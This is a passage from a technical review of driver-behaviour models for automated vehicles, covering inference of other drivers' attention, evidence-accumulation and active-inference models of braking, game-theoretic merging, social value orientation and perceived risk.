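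Cameras in the cabin avoid the need for wearables. *Driver-WM* (Chi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses video of the driver and the traffic to predict how the driver's posture will change, and its training also uses behaviour and emotion labels. An emotion label based on video describes how a driver looks, which may differ from how they feel.

Nearly all of this research measures the driver of the equipped car, which is useful for judging whether that driver can take over control. But an automated vehicle joining a motorway from a slip road cannot use a wristband or questionnaire to measure the state of a driver already on the motorway.

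### Inferring the state of a driver in another car

*Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) explores whether an automated vehicle can drive more safely and efficiently by estimating other drivers' internal states and using those estimates to plan. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, describe how a vehicle can make such estimates using a driver model. If the model predicts how attentive and inattentive drivers behave, the vehicle can compare both predictions with the behaviour it observes and update its estimate of whether the driver is attentive.

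Here is an invented example. Suppose 10% of motorway drivers are inattentive as they pass a slip road. When a merging car appears, an inattentive driver fails to slow down with probability 0.9 and an attentive driver with probability 0.3. If the driver does not slow down, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{inattentive}\mid\text{no slowing})=\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.3}=0.25$$

Seeing the driver fail to slow raises the probability of inattention from 10% to 25%, but the driver is still three times as likely to be attentive. Many attentive drivers also fail to slow, out of hostility or because they expect the other car to yield. If attentive drivers failed to slow 80% of the time, the probability of inattention would rise only to 11%.

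Watching the driver for longer adds little information, because successive observations are not independent. An attentive driver who has decided to hold their speed will keep holding it, so each further reading mostly repeats the earlier ones. If the vehicle treats the readings as independent, the probability that the driver is inattentive rises to 50% when the driver still hasn't slowed a moment later. A vehicle that updates ten times a second on this assumption would soon put that probability close to 100%, with very little evidence.

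### Testing another driver's reaction

The vehicle can get better evidence by doing something that attentive and inattentive drivers would respond to differently. Suppose it edges towards the motorway lane, and only 5% of attentive drivers don't react, while 90% of inattentive drivers still don't. The probability that the driver is inattentive then rises from 10% to 67% if the driver doesn't react, and falls to about 1% if they do.

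Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, turned this into a planning method. The vehicle keeps a probability for each possible state of the other driver and measures its uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when the states are equally likely. It chooses actions that should reduce the entropy most on average, while avoiding collisions and making progress. In the invented example, the entropy starts at 0.47 bits. Watching passively should reduce it to an average of 0.37, and edging over to an average of 0.20.

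Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried the method in a simple driving simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. In active trials, the automated car probed their attention by nudging into their lane, braking in front of them or inching into a junction. In passive trials, it only observed them. Across both types of trial, the average estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted drivers. The estimates were more accurate in the active trials. When a driver seemed distracted, the car moved back into its own lane or braked less.

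The labels are doubtful here too. Sadigh and colleagues represented a distracted driver by reducing the weight that their model of an attentive driver gives to avoiding collisions. The resulting model also describes a reckless driver who has seen the other car. The experiment included only attentive and distracted people, so it could not show whether the method would confuse distraction with recklessness.

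The method also assumes that the driver's state stays fixed during the encounter. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that probing could change it, for example by making a defensive driver more aggressive. They did not test whether people accept being probed. More recent research still uses probing. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) applies the entropy measure to the other driver's intention and to the different ways they might carry it out. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) treats probing as part of a two-way exchange in which the vehicle's movement also affects what the other driver believes about the vehicle.

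## Perception, attention and the timing of a driver's response

An automated vehicle can tell an attentive driver from an inattentive one only if it can estimate how soon each would respond. Many driver models use a fixed reaction time, for example 1 s between the car ahead braking and the driver behind starting to brake. This doesn't work because response times vary systematically. Drivers respond sooner when a danger grows quickly, and later when they are looking elsewhere.

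*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications on the timing of road users' decisions. It describes recordings of real rear-end crashes and near-crashes in which drivers braked at a time that depended on how quickly the situation became critical, rather than after a fixed delay.

It is also often unclear when to start measuring a reaction time. In a laboratory, measurement can start when a light comes on, but a car on a slip road may drift towards the motorway lane so gradually that no single moment counts as the stimulus. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) describes measuring from when events begin to depart from what the driver expected.

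### Looming

Looming is the rate at which an approaching object's image grows on the driver's retina. For a car of width $w$ at distance $d$, with the gap closing at speed $\Delta v$, it is approximately

$$\dot{\varphi}\approx\frac{w\,\Delta v}{d^{2}}$$

Halving the distance makes looming four times as strong. People can't detect looming below a certain rate, and one published estimate of this threshold is 0.00215 radians per second. At that threshold, a driver 50 m behind a car 1.72 m wide could not see the gap closing until the closing speed reached about 3.1 m/s. At 100 m, it would have to reach 12.5 m/s. A driver in the IDM responds to any speed difference, however small, at any distance.

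### Evidence accumulation

A driver who has detected looming still needs time to decide that it calls for braking. Evidence accumulation is a theory of decision in which noisy evidence adds up over time until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. In its standard form, the accumulated evidence $E$ changes as

$$dE = k(t)\,dt+\sigma\,dW$$

where $k(t)$ is the rate at which evidence arrives, and the second term adds random noise. Models of braking usually make $k$ depend on looming. Many models also add a short delay for seeing the scene and moving the foot.

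Suppose there is no noise or extra delay, evidence arrives at a rate of $2t$, and the threshold is 1. The evidence accumulated after $t$ seconds is $t^2$, so the driver responds at 1.0 s. If the driver's eyes are off the road for the first 0.8 s, accumulation starts only then, and the driver responds when $t^2-0.8^2=1$, at about 1.28 s. This is only 0.48 s after looking back, because evidence arrives faster as the danger grows.

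| Evidence rate | Where the driver looks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | At the road | 1.41 s |
| $2t$ | At the road | 1.00 s |
| $4t$ | At the road | 0.71 s |
| $2t$ | Away for the first 0.8 s, seeing nothing of the car ahead | 1.28 s |
| $2t$ | Away for the first 0.8 s, taking in half the evidence from the corner of the eye | 1.15 s |

A fixed reaction time of 1 s cannot reproduce these results. If the reaction time starts when the danger starts, the distracted driver responds at 1.0 s, as if they had never looked away. If it starts when they look back, they respond at 1.8 s.

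The last row of the table is probably the more realistic description of a glance away. Svärd (2023), in *Computational driver behavior models for vehicle safety applications*, fitted an accumulation model of braking to real crashes and near-crashes. The fit improved when looming still counted during glances off the road, but with less weight. In a driving simulator, Svärd also found that the further people's gaze was from the road ahead, the longer they took to brake and the more often they missed the event. The time they took to look back did not depend on the angle. A model that treats drivers as simply attentive or distracted would therefore leave out some of the effect of gaze direction on braking.

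The case for accumulation is reasonably good. The main alternative is a perceptual threshold, in which the driver responds as soon as looming reaches a certain value, regardless of how long that takes. A review by Bontje and colleagues found seven publications comparing the two. Five favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement and one favoured the threshold. However, two of the five used the same data, and the other three share an author who also co-wrote the review. In one of the five, an ordinary statistical regression predicted brake timing better than the accumulation model did.

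An early model from 2014 braked at about the right time behind cars that were slowing down, but too soon behind cars that were already stopped. The role of brake lights is unclear, because they have a large weight in one model but barely improve its fit, and have no weight in a closely related model. Brake lights and looming tend to appear together, so an experiment would have to separate them to show the effect of each.

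The more serious gap for a model of psychological state is probably in how researchers fit accumulation models. Half of the 28 publications fitted one set of parameters to all participants, which describes an average driver who may not resemble anyone in the sample. Only ten of the 28 tested an accumulation model on data not used to fit it. Researchers have also used accumulation models for pedestrians deciding when to cross.

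### When a driver looks back

The worked example takes the 0.8 s glance as given. *A computational model for driver's cognitive state, visual perception and intermittent attention* (Pekkanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2018) models a driver who looks back at the car ahead when they are no longer sure what to do with the pedals.

The simulated driver holds 512 guesses about their own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the speed difference. While the driver is not looking, the model projects each guess forward in time, assuming that the car ahead speeds up or slows down at random, so the guesses spread out. The model then uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to compute an acceleration for each guess. The driver applies the average acceleration, and the standard deviation measures their uncertainty about the right action. When this uncertainty exceeds a personal threshold, the driver takes a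 0.3 s glance, and the model gives more weight to the guesses that fit what the driver sees.

Uncertainty about the other car's speed isn't always a reason to look, because its effect on the right action depends on the gap. In the running IDM example, a driver at 20 m/s might not know whether the leader is 2 m/s slower or 2 m/s faster. At a gap of 40 m, the right action ranges from braking at 0.66 m/s² to accelerating at 0.65 m/s². At 100 m, it ranges only from accelerating at 0.57 m/s² to 0.78 m/s². The range is about six times as wide at the shorter gap, so drivers who keep longer headways should be able to look away for longer.

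To test this, Pekkanen and colleagues had 40 people follow a car on a disused airport runway and in virtual reality, where 37 completed the task. A screen blocked the drivers' view of the car ahead. Pressing a button cleared it for 0.3 s, and the drivers had to use as few of these glances as possible. The car ahead changed randomly between 20, 40 and 60 km/h.

Drivers who kept longer headways went longer between glances, with a correlation of 0.76 in the real car and 0.73 in virtual reality. The model produced a similar relationship when the researchers varied only the preferred headway. This result is better evidence for the model than its match to each driver's typical headway and time between glances, because the researchers had chosen three parameters per driver partly to reproduce those two values.

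The model did worse on changes within a single drive. In its simulations, the time between glances followed the headway fairly closely from moment to moment, with typical correlations of 0.65 using parameters from the real-car drives and 0.45 using those from virtual reality. The human drivers' correlations were only 0.15 and 0.19, respectively. Pekkanen and colleagues suggest that these were low partly because the leader drove so gently, but the simulated drivers followed a similar leader and still showed higher correlations. Real drivers may look back partly out of habit, regardless of headway.

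The simulated drivers crashed in about 1% of trials. The human drivers never crashed on the runway and crashed in 3.3% of virtual-reality trials, with a wide margin of error. The task was also unusual because typical headways were longer than on ordinary roads (4.1 s in the real car and 3.4 s in virtual reality) and the screen blocked even the peripheral view that Svärd found drivers can use.

### Active inference, step by step

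Active inference is a theory from computational neuroscience in which an organism acts to bring about the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty about the world. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used it to model how drivers pass an object that blocks their view and how they divide their glances between the road and another task. That model would respond unrealistically fast in an emergency. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to sudden conflicts. The extended model repeats the following steps every 0.2 s.

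The simulated driver estimates the other car's distance and speed from the size of its image and how fast that image grows (looming), both perceived with some noise. The driver does not notice looming below a detection threshold. The same visual error produces a larger error in distance when the other car is far away, so the driver is less certain about distant cars.

The simulated driver predicts the other car's movement by considering 75 possible paths over the next 6 s. The model gives more weight to paths that follow traffic norms, such as staying in lane or giving way, because the driver would swerve away from harmless oncoming traffic if every physically possible path counted equally. Once the other car visibly breaks a norm, the driver stops assuming that the car will follow it and gives more weight to the dangerous paths.

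**Accumulated surprise.** The driver already has a plan, which is a sequence of pedal and steering actions. At each step the model compares the outcome expected from this plan with the best outcome possible, and the shortfall is the surprise $\varepsilon_t$. It adds up as

$$E_t=E_{t-1}+\lambda\,\varepsilon_t$$

When $E$ reaches 1, the driver makes a new plan. Reaching 1 takes 2 s if each step adds 0.1, and 0.4 s if each adds 0.5. This is again evidence accumulation, but the evidence is how badly the current plan is going, so the same mechanism works for a braking car and for one that crosses the centre line.

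To find a new plan, the model draws 100 candidates at random, keeps the best ten, and draws another 100 similar to those. It does this for ten rounds, which often yields a decent plan but not the best one. The driver also needs 0.2 s to move a foot between the pedals.

The best plan is the one with the lowest expected free energy, $G$, a sum over the next 6 s:

$$G=-\sum_{\tau}\left(\text{pragmatic value}_\tau+\text{epistemic value}_\tau\right)$$

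Pragmatic value is high when the modelled driver keeps their speed, stays in lane, uses the controls gently and avoids danger. Driving in the oncoming lane scores −1,000 and a collision at 10 m/s scores −10,000, so the driver will cross the centre line to avoid a crash. Epistemic value is high when a plan should yield useful information, such as moving over to see past a parked lorry.

### Three conflicts

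Schumann and colleagues adjusted thirteen parameters by hand until the model roughly matched human behaviour in two kinds of conflict. They then kept the same values for a third kind.

In the first conflict, a car ahead brakes hard. In one simulated case, both cars were travelling at 15 m/s with a time gap of 1.5 s. The simulated driver took 0.6 s to perceive the braking, another 0.6 s to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 s to change pedals, for a response time of 1.4 s. Across 896 simulations, response times rose with the time gap, much as in a meta-analysis of human drivers. The simulated drivers also braked harder in more urgent conflicts, as people do in recordings of real traffic. At gaps of 0.5 to 1.5 s, the response time stayed at about 1 s, and the shortest gap led to some collisions. The human data don't cover gaps that short and aren't detailed enough to check the model's choices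 between braking and swerving.

The second conflict is an oncoming car that crosses the centre line. Schumann and colleagues compared the model with a driving-simulator study at the University of Leeds, which had 21 or 22 drives for each of three crossing angles. When the car cut across steeply, most drivers escaped towards the opposite lane. When it came only partly into their lane, most escaped towards the shoulder. At the middle angle, the car headed straight for them and most crashed. The model reproduced all three patterns, crashing in 82.3% of runs at the middle angle.

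People typically responded 3.5 to 4.5 s after the other car began to cross, and the model's median times were close to theirs overall. However, the model did not reproduce people's tendency to steer sooner when the incursion was shallower, and in the shallow case it typically steered at least half a second later than they did.

In the unseen third conflict, a car turns right on a red light into the driver's lane without giving way. The human data came from a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, which tested two versions of the conflict. Schumann and colleagues used only each person's first encounter, 26 per version, because people began to anticipate the later ones. In the version where the other car stopped before pulling out, both the drivers and the model avoided most collisions. In the version where it turned without stopping, both responded faster but often crashed. The model's median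 response times were generally within 0.2 s of the drivers'.

This is the best evidence for the model, since a model with thirteen adjustable parameters might fit two situations without describing either correctly. However, the researchers had to program which norm the driver expects others to follow in each conflict, including giving way at the junction. All the results for the second and third conflicts come from simulators.

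The simulated drivers crashed slightly less often than human drivers when the other car turned without stopping. About a tenth of the human drivers in that version crashed without reacting at all, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model doesn't include distraction. The simulated response times also varied less than the human ones, as expected when every simulated driver has the same parameters. Two of those parameters, $\lambda$ and the penalty for a collision, need careful tuning because modest changes to either make the fit much worse.

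### Why the simulated driver crashes

Schumann and colleagues also removed the model's mechanisms one at a time and repeated the simulations.

| Mechanism removed | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Evidence accumulation | Responses far too fast. No crashes with the car that turned without stopping, but many in the shallow incursion |
| Uncertainty about the other car's path | No crashes with the oncoming or turning car |
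| Expectation that others follow norms | Almost no crashes at the junction |
| Looming threshold | Braking sooner than people do at long gaps |
| Delay in changing pedals | Braking about 0.2 s sooner |
| Epistemic value | Little change |

The shallow-incursion crashes in the top row happened because the simulated driver braked to a stop before it was clear which way to steer, and could then no longer swerve. In most other cases, removing a human limitation made the driver safer. For example, giving the driver ten times as many candidate plans cut crashes at the middle angle from 82.3% to 51.6%. In the model, attentive people therefore crash because they expect the other driver to comply, cannot tell where the other car will go, and have no time to consider many ways out.

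The last row weakens the case for active inference in particular. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that without epistemic value, the model is close to an ordinary planner that minimises expected costs. These three conflicts support the mechanisms for perception, prediction and accumulation, but they do little to show that a driver needs to minimise free energy. Epistemic value matters more when something blocks the driver's view.

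### Emotion as an output

*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework to calculate two rough measures of emotion. Valence, how good or bad the driver feels, is positive when events turn out better than the driver expected and negative when worse. Arousal, how alert the driver is, depends on uncertainty about whether there will be a collision, and is highest when a collision is as likely as not.

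When another car ignores a give-way sign, the simulated driver's valence falls and arousal rises, which the paper labels anger. But just before an unavoidable crash, arousal drops because the driver is now certain of the outcome. This seems wrong for a real person, and the paper's explanation is that the model leaves out uncertainty about injury. The researchers have not compared these emotions with human data. The emotions also don't affect the simulated driving, so they can't yet explain why an angry driver closes a gap.

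### Responding is not yet interacting

The collision-avoidance model represents a driver's response to another car but not interaction between the two, because the simulated driver assumes that nothing they do will change the other car's path. In the tests, the other cars did follow their own course regardless. This is a fair simplification for a car that swerves across the road a few seconds before impact, but not for most encounters at a slip road. A motorway driver in this model could brake for a merging car, but could not speed up to discourage it or flash the headlights to invite it in. Schumann, Engström and colleagues have since extended the model to two simulated drivers who interact, in *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*.

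## Strategic reasoning and regard for others between drivers

A motorway driver who speeds up to discourage a merging car expects the merging driver to notice and fall back. Traffic researchers first modelled this kind of anticipation formally with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) traces the first such model of merging to Kita in 1999. In 2007, Liu and colleagues removed the assumption that the cars keep a constant speed, and many similar models followed.

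### A merge as a payoff table

In this invented example, the motorway driver can hold their speed or make room, and the merging driver can go or wait. Making room lowers the motorway driver's payoff by 2. Waiting lowers the merging driver's payoff by 5, because the slip road is running out. A near-collision lowers each driver's payoff by 20. The motorway driver's payoff comes first in each cell.

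| | Merging driver goes | Merging driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway driver holds speed | −20, −20 | 0, −5 |
| Motorway driver makes room | −2, 0 | −2, −5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither driver could gain by changing only their own choice. This table has two. In one, the motorway driver holds speed and the merging driver waits, and the merging driver would do worse by going. In the other, the motorway driver makes room and the merging driver goes, and the motorway driver would do worse by holding speed.

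Both outcomes are stable, so the theory does not predict who yields. Each driver prefers that the other give way, and if both expect this, they nearly collide. The total loss is smaller when the motorway driver makes room (2 instead of 5), but neither driver's payoff depends on the total.

In another equilibrium, both drivers choose at random, with the motorway driver holding speed a quarter of the time and the merging driver going a tenth of the time. Both would give way in about two-thirds of merges, which seems a poor description of motorway traffic. A modeller has to add something to the payoff table to predict who yields.

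### Leaders, followers and levels of reasoning

A model can also specify who moves first. In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, the leader commits first and the follower responds. A motorway driver who leads will hold speed, knowing that the merging driver will then wait, whereas a merging driver who leads will go. Yoo and Langari use this structure for optional lane changes and make the driver who wants to change lanes the leader, regardless of the cars' positions. That is reasonable when one driver clearly starts the manoeuvre. At a slip road, though, the two drivers are still settling who leads, and the model fixes this in advance.

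Level-k reasoning limits how far ahead each driver thinks. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule and ignores what others might do. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver the best response to a level-1 driver, and so on. If level-0 drivers simply carry on, the payoff table gives these choices:

| Level | Motorway driver | Merging driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Holds speed | Goes |
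| 1 | Makes room | Waits |
| 2 | Holds speed | Goes |

A level-1 driver and a level-2 driver merge smoothly. Two level-1 drivers both give way, and two level-2 drivers nearly collide, because each has misjudged how the other thinks. The model can therefore produce the hesitation and misunderstandings that an equilibrium rules out. *Act to Reason* (Köprülü and Yıldız, 2021) lets drivers switch level as the surrounding traffic changes, and its simulated merges were more realistic than those with fixed levels.

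Noisy choice allows for mistakes. The driver chooses action $a$, with expected payoff $U(a)$, with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda U(a')}}$$

where a higher $\lambda$ means fewer mistakes. Suppose the motorway driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other car will go. Holding speed then has an expected payoff of −1 and making room −2. With $\lambda=1$, the driver holds speed 73% of the time. If the chance that the other car goes were 50%, the driver would almost never hold speed. Cheap mistakes are common and expensive ones are rare, which seems right for driving.

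In a quantal response equilibrium, both drivers choose with some random error, and each correctly allows for the other's error. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted this equilibrium to recorded left turns across oncoming traffic in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*. They also cite a lane-changing model of this type that predicted drivers' choices with 91.5% accuracy.

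### Fitting the games to recorded traffic

In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) combined level-k reasoning with noisy choice and fitted the resulting model to recordings of forced merges. They used 30 encounters to learn how much drivers value progress, comfort and safety, while inferring each driver's reasoning level from their movements. They then used the model to regenerate 15 other encounters.

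| Model | Correct decisions to yield or not |
|---|---|
| Each driver's level inferred | 93% |
| Every driver at level 1 | 73% |
| Leader and follower fixed in advance | 60% |

The level-1 model failed much as expected from the table of levels. In one encounter, both simulated drivers tended to yield until one had to merge because the lane was ending. The fitted values look plausible, since drivers with right of way cared more about progress and comfort and left more responsibility for safety to the other driver.

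With 15 test encounters, however, the gap between 93% and 73% is about three encounters. The leader-follower comparison is also weak evidence against leader-follower games in general, because Tian and colleagues tested a version in which each driver responded to the path the other had taken in the recording. Both drivers could therefore end up accommodating each other.

In a much larger comparison, *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) tested 25 game-theoretic models on 3,913 road users and 43,765 decision points at a busy urban junction. A different model, Nash equilibrium with noisy choice, fitted best, ahead of the level-k models, though the results depended strongly on the situation. Drivers at a junction may know which equilibrium to expect from the traffic lights and priority rules, whereas in a forced merge they have more room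 to misjudge each other. Both studies support noisy choice, but the case for level-k reasoning is less settled.

A model can also fit well because it is flexible. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) gives each driver an adjustable target level of safety, which makes it easier to match whatever the driver did. Even so, it was sometimes hard to find one consistent level for impatient drivers who crept forward while waiting to turn left.

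### Social value orientation

None of the drivers so far cares what happens to anyone else. Social value orientation, the angle φ that the money-sharing questionnaire measures, adds this concern:

$$U=\cos\varphi\; r_{\text{self}}+\sin\varphi\; r_{\text{other}}$$

Here $r_{\text{self}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$ are the rewards to the driver and to the other person. A driver with φ = 0° considers only their own reward, one with φ = 45° weighs both equally, and one with φ = 90° considers only the other's. A driver with φ = −45° wants their own reward to exceed the other's.

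In the payoff table, making room for a driver who would otherwise wait costs the motorway driver 2 and gives the merging driver 5. The motorway driver gains from yielding when

$$-2\cos\varphi+5\sin\varphi>0,\quad\text{so}\quad \tan\varphi>0.4$$

The driver therefore yields once φ exceeds about 22°. If the driver is late and loses 4 by yielding, the threshold rises to about 39°. A driver with φ = 30° would make room on an ordinary day but hold speed when late, even though they care about others just as much.

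The calculation also assumes that the merging driver will use the gap. If the merging driver waits, the driver who makes room loses 2 and helps nobody, so even a considerate driver does better to hold speed. Both equilibria in the original table remain when φ = 30°. Regard for others can make a driver willing to yield, but the two drivers still have to coordinate.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied this idea to motorway merging. They modelled each merge as a game of simultaneous choices, since neither driver clearly leads, and learned the reward functions from recorded traffic on US Highway 101. To estimate φ, they predicted a driver's path for many candidate angles and gave more weight to the angles whose predictions were closest to the actual path. They tested the method on 92 merges.

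| Prediction model | Squared position error, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats the others as obstacles keeping to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed φ for each encounter | 0.821 |
| Game with φ re-estimated during the encounter | 0.753 |

The game between selfish drivers reduced the error by only 5%, so most of the improvement came from φ. But a number adjusted to fit a driver's recent behaviour should improve predictions of the next few seconds whether or not it measures regard for others. The estimated φ largely describes what the car did. In one merge, the motorway driver's φ was near zero at first, rose as the car dropped back to open a gap, and fell again when the driver closed up afterwards.

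### A stable trait or a response to the situation

Psychologists often treat social value orientation as a lasting trait. *Social value orientation and college students' aggressive behaviors* describes it as very stable over time and across contexts, and *RACE-SM* (2024), which designs merging behaviour for automated vehicles, also calls it a trait. There is good evidence that it predicts cooperation in general. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* cites a meta-analysis in which 81 of 82 papers found more cooperation among people who put group interests first. However, selfish people cooperated about as much when they had an economic incentive. The risk of a crash may similarly lead selfish drivers to cooperate.

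Other research puts more weight on the situation. Mischkowski and Glöckner (2016) found in *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs* that considerate people cooperated less the longer they deliberated, while deliberation did not affect how much selfish people cooperated.

Driving data suggest that an estimated φ depends heavily on the situation. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already on the motorway (p < 0.002). Most drivers take both roles on the same trip, so a lasting trait is unlikely to explain the difference.

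Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, found a similar pattern in 613 encounters between left-turning and oncoming cars at a junction in Shanghai. They used a related angle that weighs a driver's own progress against a shared interest in avoiding conflict. Left-turners who yielded averaged about 11°, while the oncoming drivers, who had right of way, averaged about 1°. Left-turners who went first fell into a cooperative group at about 15° and a competitive group at about −19°. The competitive group tended to start with a longer projected lead over the oncoming car (3.5 s against 2.8 s), though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The angle also changed within single encounters.

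These results are still compatible with a stable trait, since both datasets recorded drivers only as they passed one place and cannot show whether someone who makes room today will do so tomorrow. But the results do show that a modeller should not give a simulated driver one φ from a questionnaire and expect it to hold at every junction.

### Rare crashes and cumulative prospect theory

A driver may also make room because a crash looms large in their mind. Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, describes how people depart from expected payoffs when they take risks. They judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities of extreme outcomes. For a single possible loss with probability $p$, the decision weight is

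$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta}+(1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}$$

Tversky and Kahneman estimated δ at 0.69 for losses. When there are several possible losses, the theory ranks them and applies this function to their probabilities, cumulated from the worst loss, so the worst loss gets the extra weight.

Suppose holding speed carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash with a loss of 1,000, while making room means a certain loss of 2. The expected loss from holding speed is 1, so a driver who maximises expected payoff holds speed. The formula gives a probability of 0.001 a weight of about 0.0084, so the crash risk counts as a loss of about 8.4 and the driver makes room. The driver still makes room if the calculation includes the theory's assumption that each extra unit of loss matters a little less than the one before.

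It is doubtful that these weights apply to everyday driving, because they come from gambles in which the experimenter told people the odds. People who learn the odds from experience often give rare events too little weight, and most drivers have merged thousands of times without crashing. The theory may fit a driver who has just passed an accident better than one on a familiar commute.

### The objection to game-theoretic models

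Siebinga and colleagues object that models of this kind make assumptions that do not hold in traffic, including that drivers rationally maximise utility and that they do not communicate. They add that most of the models give drivers only a few discrete actions, such as yielding or merging, and so leave out how speeds and paths change during the encounter.

People do not reliably maximise utility even in simple economic games, and Siebinga and colleagues cite evidence that they don't when driving either. Models with noisy choice or level-k reasoning only partly relax the assumption that drivers maximise utility. Drivers in these models still rank their options by payoff, but they make mistakes or misjudge how others think. Schwarting and colleagues accept that drivers don't explicitly carry out this calculation, but defend it as a description of the resulting behaviour. That defence is fair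 for a model used only for prediction, but accurate predictions don't establish how drivers make their decisions.

Standard game theory also assumes that each player knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on (*Research on Intelligent Traffic Control Methods at Intersections Based on Game Theory*, 2020). But a motorway driver can't see that a merging driver is late for a flight. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) concludes that regard for others can realistically extend only to what a driver can infer, such as the other person's safety and comfort. Bounded models relax the assumption of full knowledge by estimating φ or a reasoning level during the encounter. They usually still give each simulated driver the rest of the other's payoff function, so simulated drivers know more about each other than real ones do.

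The bounded models address communication least. Game theory can represent it, since economists have long studied games in which one player's action signals something to another, but the driving models described here mostly leave it out. The left-turn data suggest that this omission matters. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, turning competitively when there was plenty of time shortened the safety gap and brought almost no gain in progress. Real drivers repeatedly turn this way, perhaps to make clear that they won't yield. A driver who values only progress and safety has no reason to send such a signal unless the model includes its effect on the other driver's beliefs. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) instead models merging drivers who communicate through movement, without assuming that they are rational.

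### Telling a considerate driver from a cautious one

A driver who makes room may care about the merging driver or may fear a crash, and the recorded movement can be the same. Zhao and colleagues point out that avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, which makes it hard to separate a driver's own reward from the other's. Their own angle doesn't solve this problem because it counts collision avoidance as a shared reward, so a selfish but frightened driver would score as cooperative.

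*Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) keeps φ, which represents consideration for others, separate from the weights drivers give to their personal objectives. A model can then represent caution and consideration separately, but telling them apart requires data in which they lead to different behaviour.

| Change to the merge | Considerate driver | Cautious driver |
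|---|---|---|
| The merging driver has more to gain, with the danger unchanged | Makes room more often | No change |
| Holding speed becomes more dangerous | Makes room more often | Makes room more often |
| Making room becomes slightly risky because a lorry is close behind | May still make room | Holds speed |

Tense merges are therefore the least useful for distinguishing considerate drivers from cautious ones, because both types yield. A better experiment would keep the danger constant and vary how much the merging driver gains. If the gain in the payoff example fell from 5 to 1, a considerate driver would yield only with a φ above about 63°, while a purely cautious driver would behave as before.

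Some evidence suggests that caution is not the whole explanation. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports a representative German survey about how automated vehicles should drive. Respondents would accept risk to themselves for the benefit of other road users, which someone who cared only about their own safety would not do. However, they were choosing manoeuvres in a graphical display, not driving.

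## Risk, belief and implicit communication when two drivers merge

A driver who makes room out of caution is responding to how dangerous the merge feels. This perceived risk differs from the objective probability of a crash, which is the fraction of times the same situation would end in a crash if it were repeated many times. A driver who hasn't checked the mirror perceives no risk from a car that is about to hit them, and a nervous driver may brake for a car that would have passed well clear.

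### Risk thresholds and risk fields

In the 1970s, the psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed that drivers feel no risk most of the time and correct their driving only when perceived risk crosses a threshold. In Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory, each driver instead has a level of risk they are willing to accept. A driver who feels safer than that will take more risk, for example by speeding up, and one who feels less safe will take less.

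Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, turned the threshold idea into a model that can drive. The model uses a "driver's risk field", a two-dimensional map of how likely the driver believes an event is at each place on and beside the road. It multiplies this probability by the event's consequence. On an invented scale, a 1% chance of hitting a tree with a consequence of 1,000 adds 10 to the perceived risk, while a 10% chance of clipping a cone with a consequence of 10 adds 1. The simulated driver keeps the perceived risk below a threshold.

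The model's predictions agreed with published findings on seven aspects of driving, including bends, lane width, car-following and oncoming traffic. However, it describes one driver at a time, whereas at a slip road each driver's response changes the risk the other perceives.

### An experiment with two drivers and no right of way

How two drivers interact when they merge is difficult to study in recorded traffic, because researchers cannot choose where the cars start and have to reconstruct the accelerations from the recorded positions. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) instead used two linked simulators, so that two people drove in the same virtual traffic scene.

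Eighteen people took part in nine fixed pairs. Each person saw the road from above on their own screen, with two lanes joining at a single point. The cars started in a tunnel, where the drivers could see both speeds but not change them. About 50 m before the merge point, the drivers gained control of the accelerator and brake. They could not steer, and neither had right of way. A partition separated the drivers and they wore headphones playing music, so they could communicate only through the movement of their cars.

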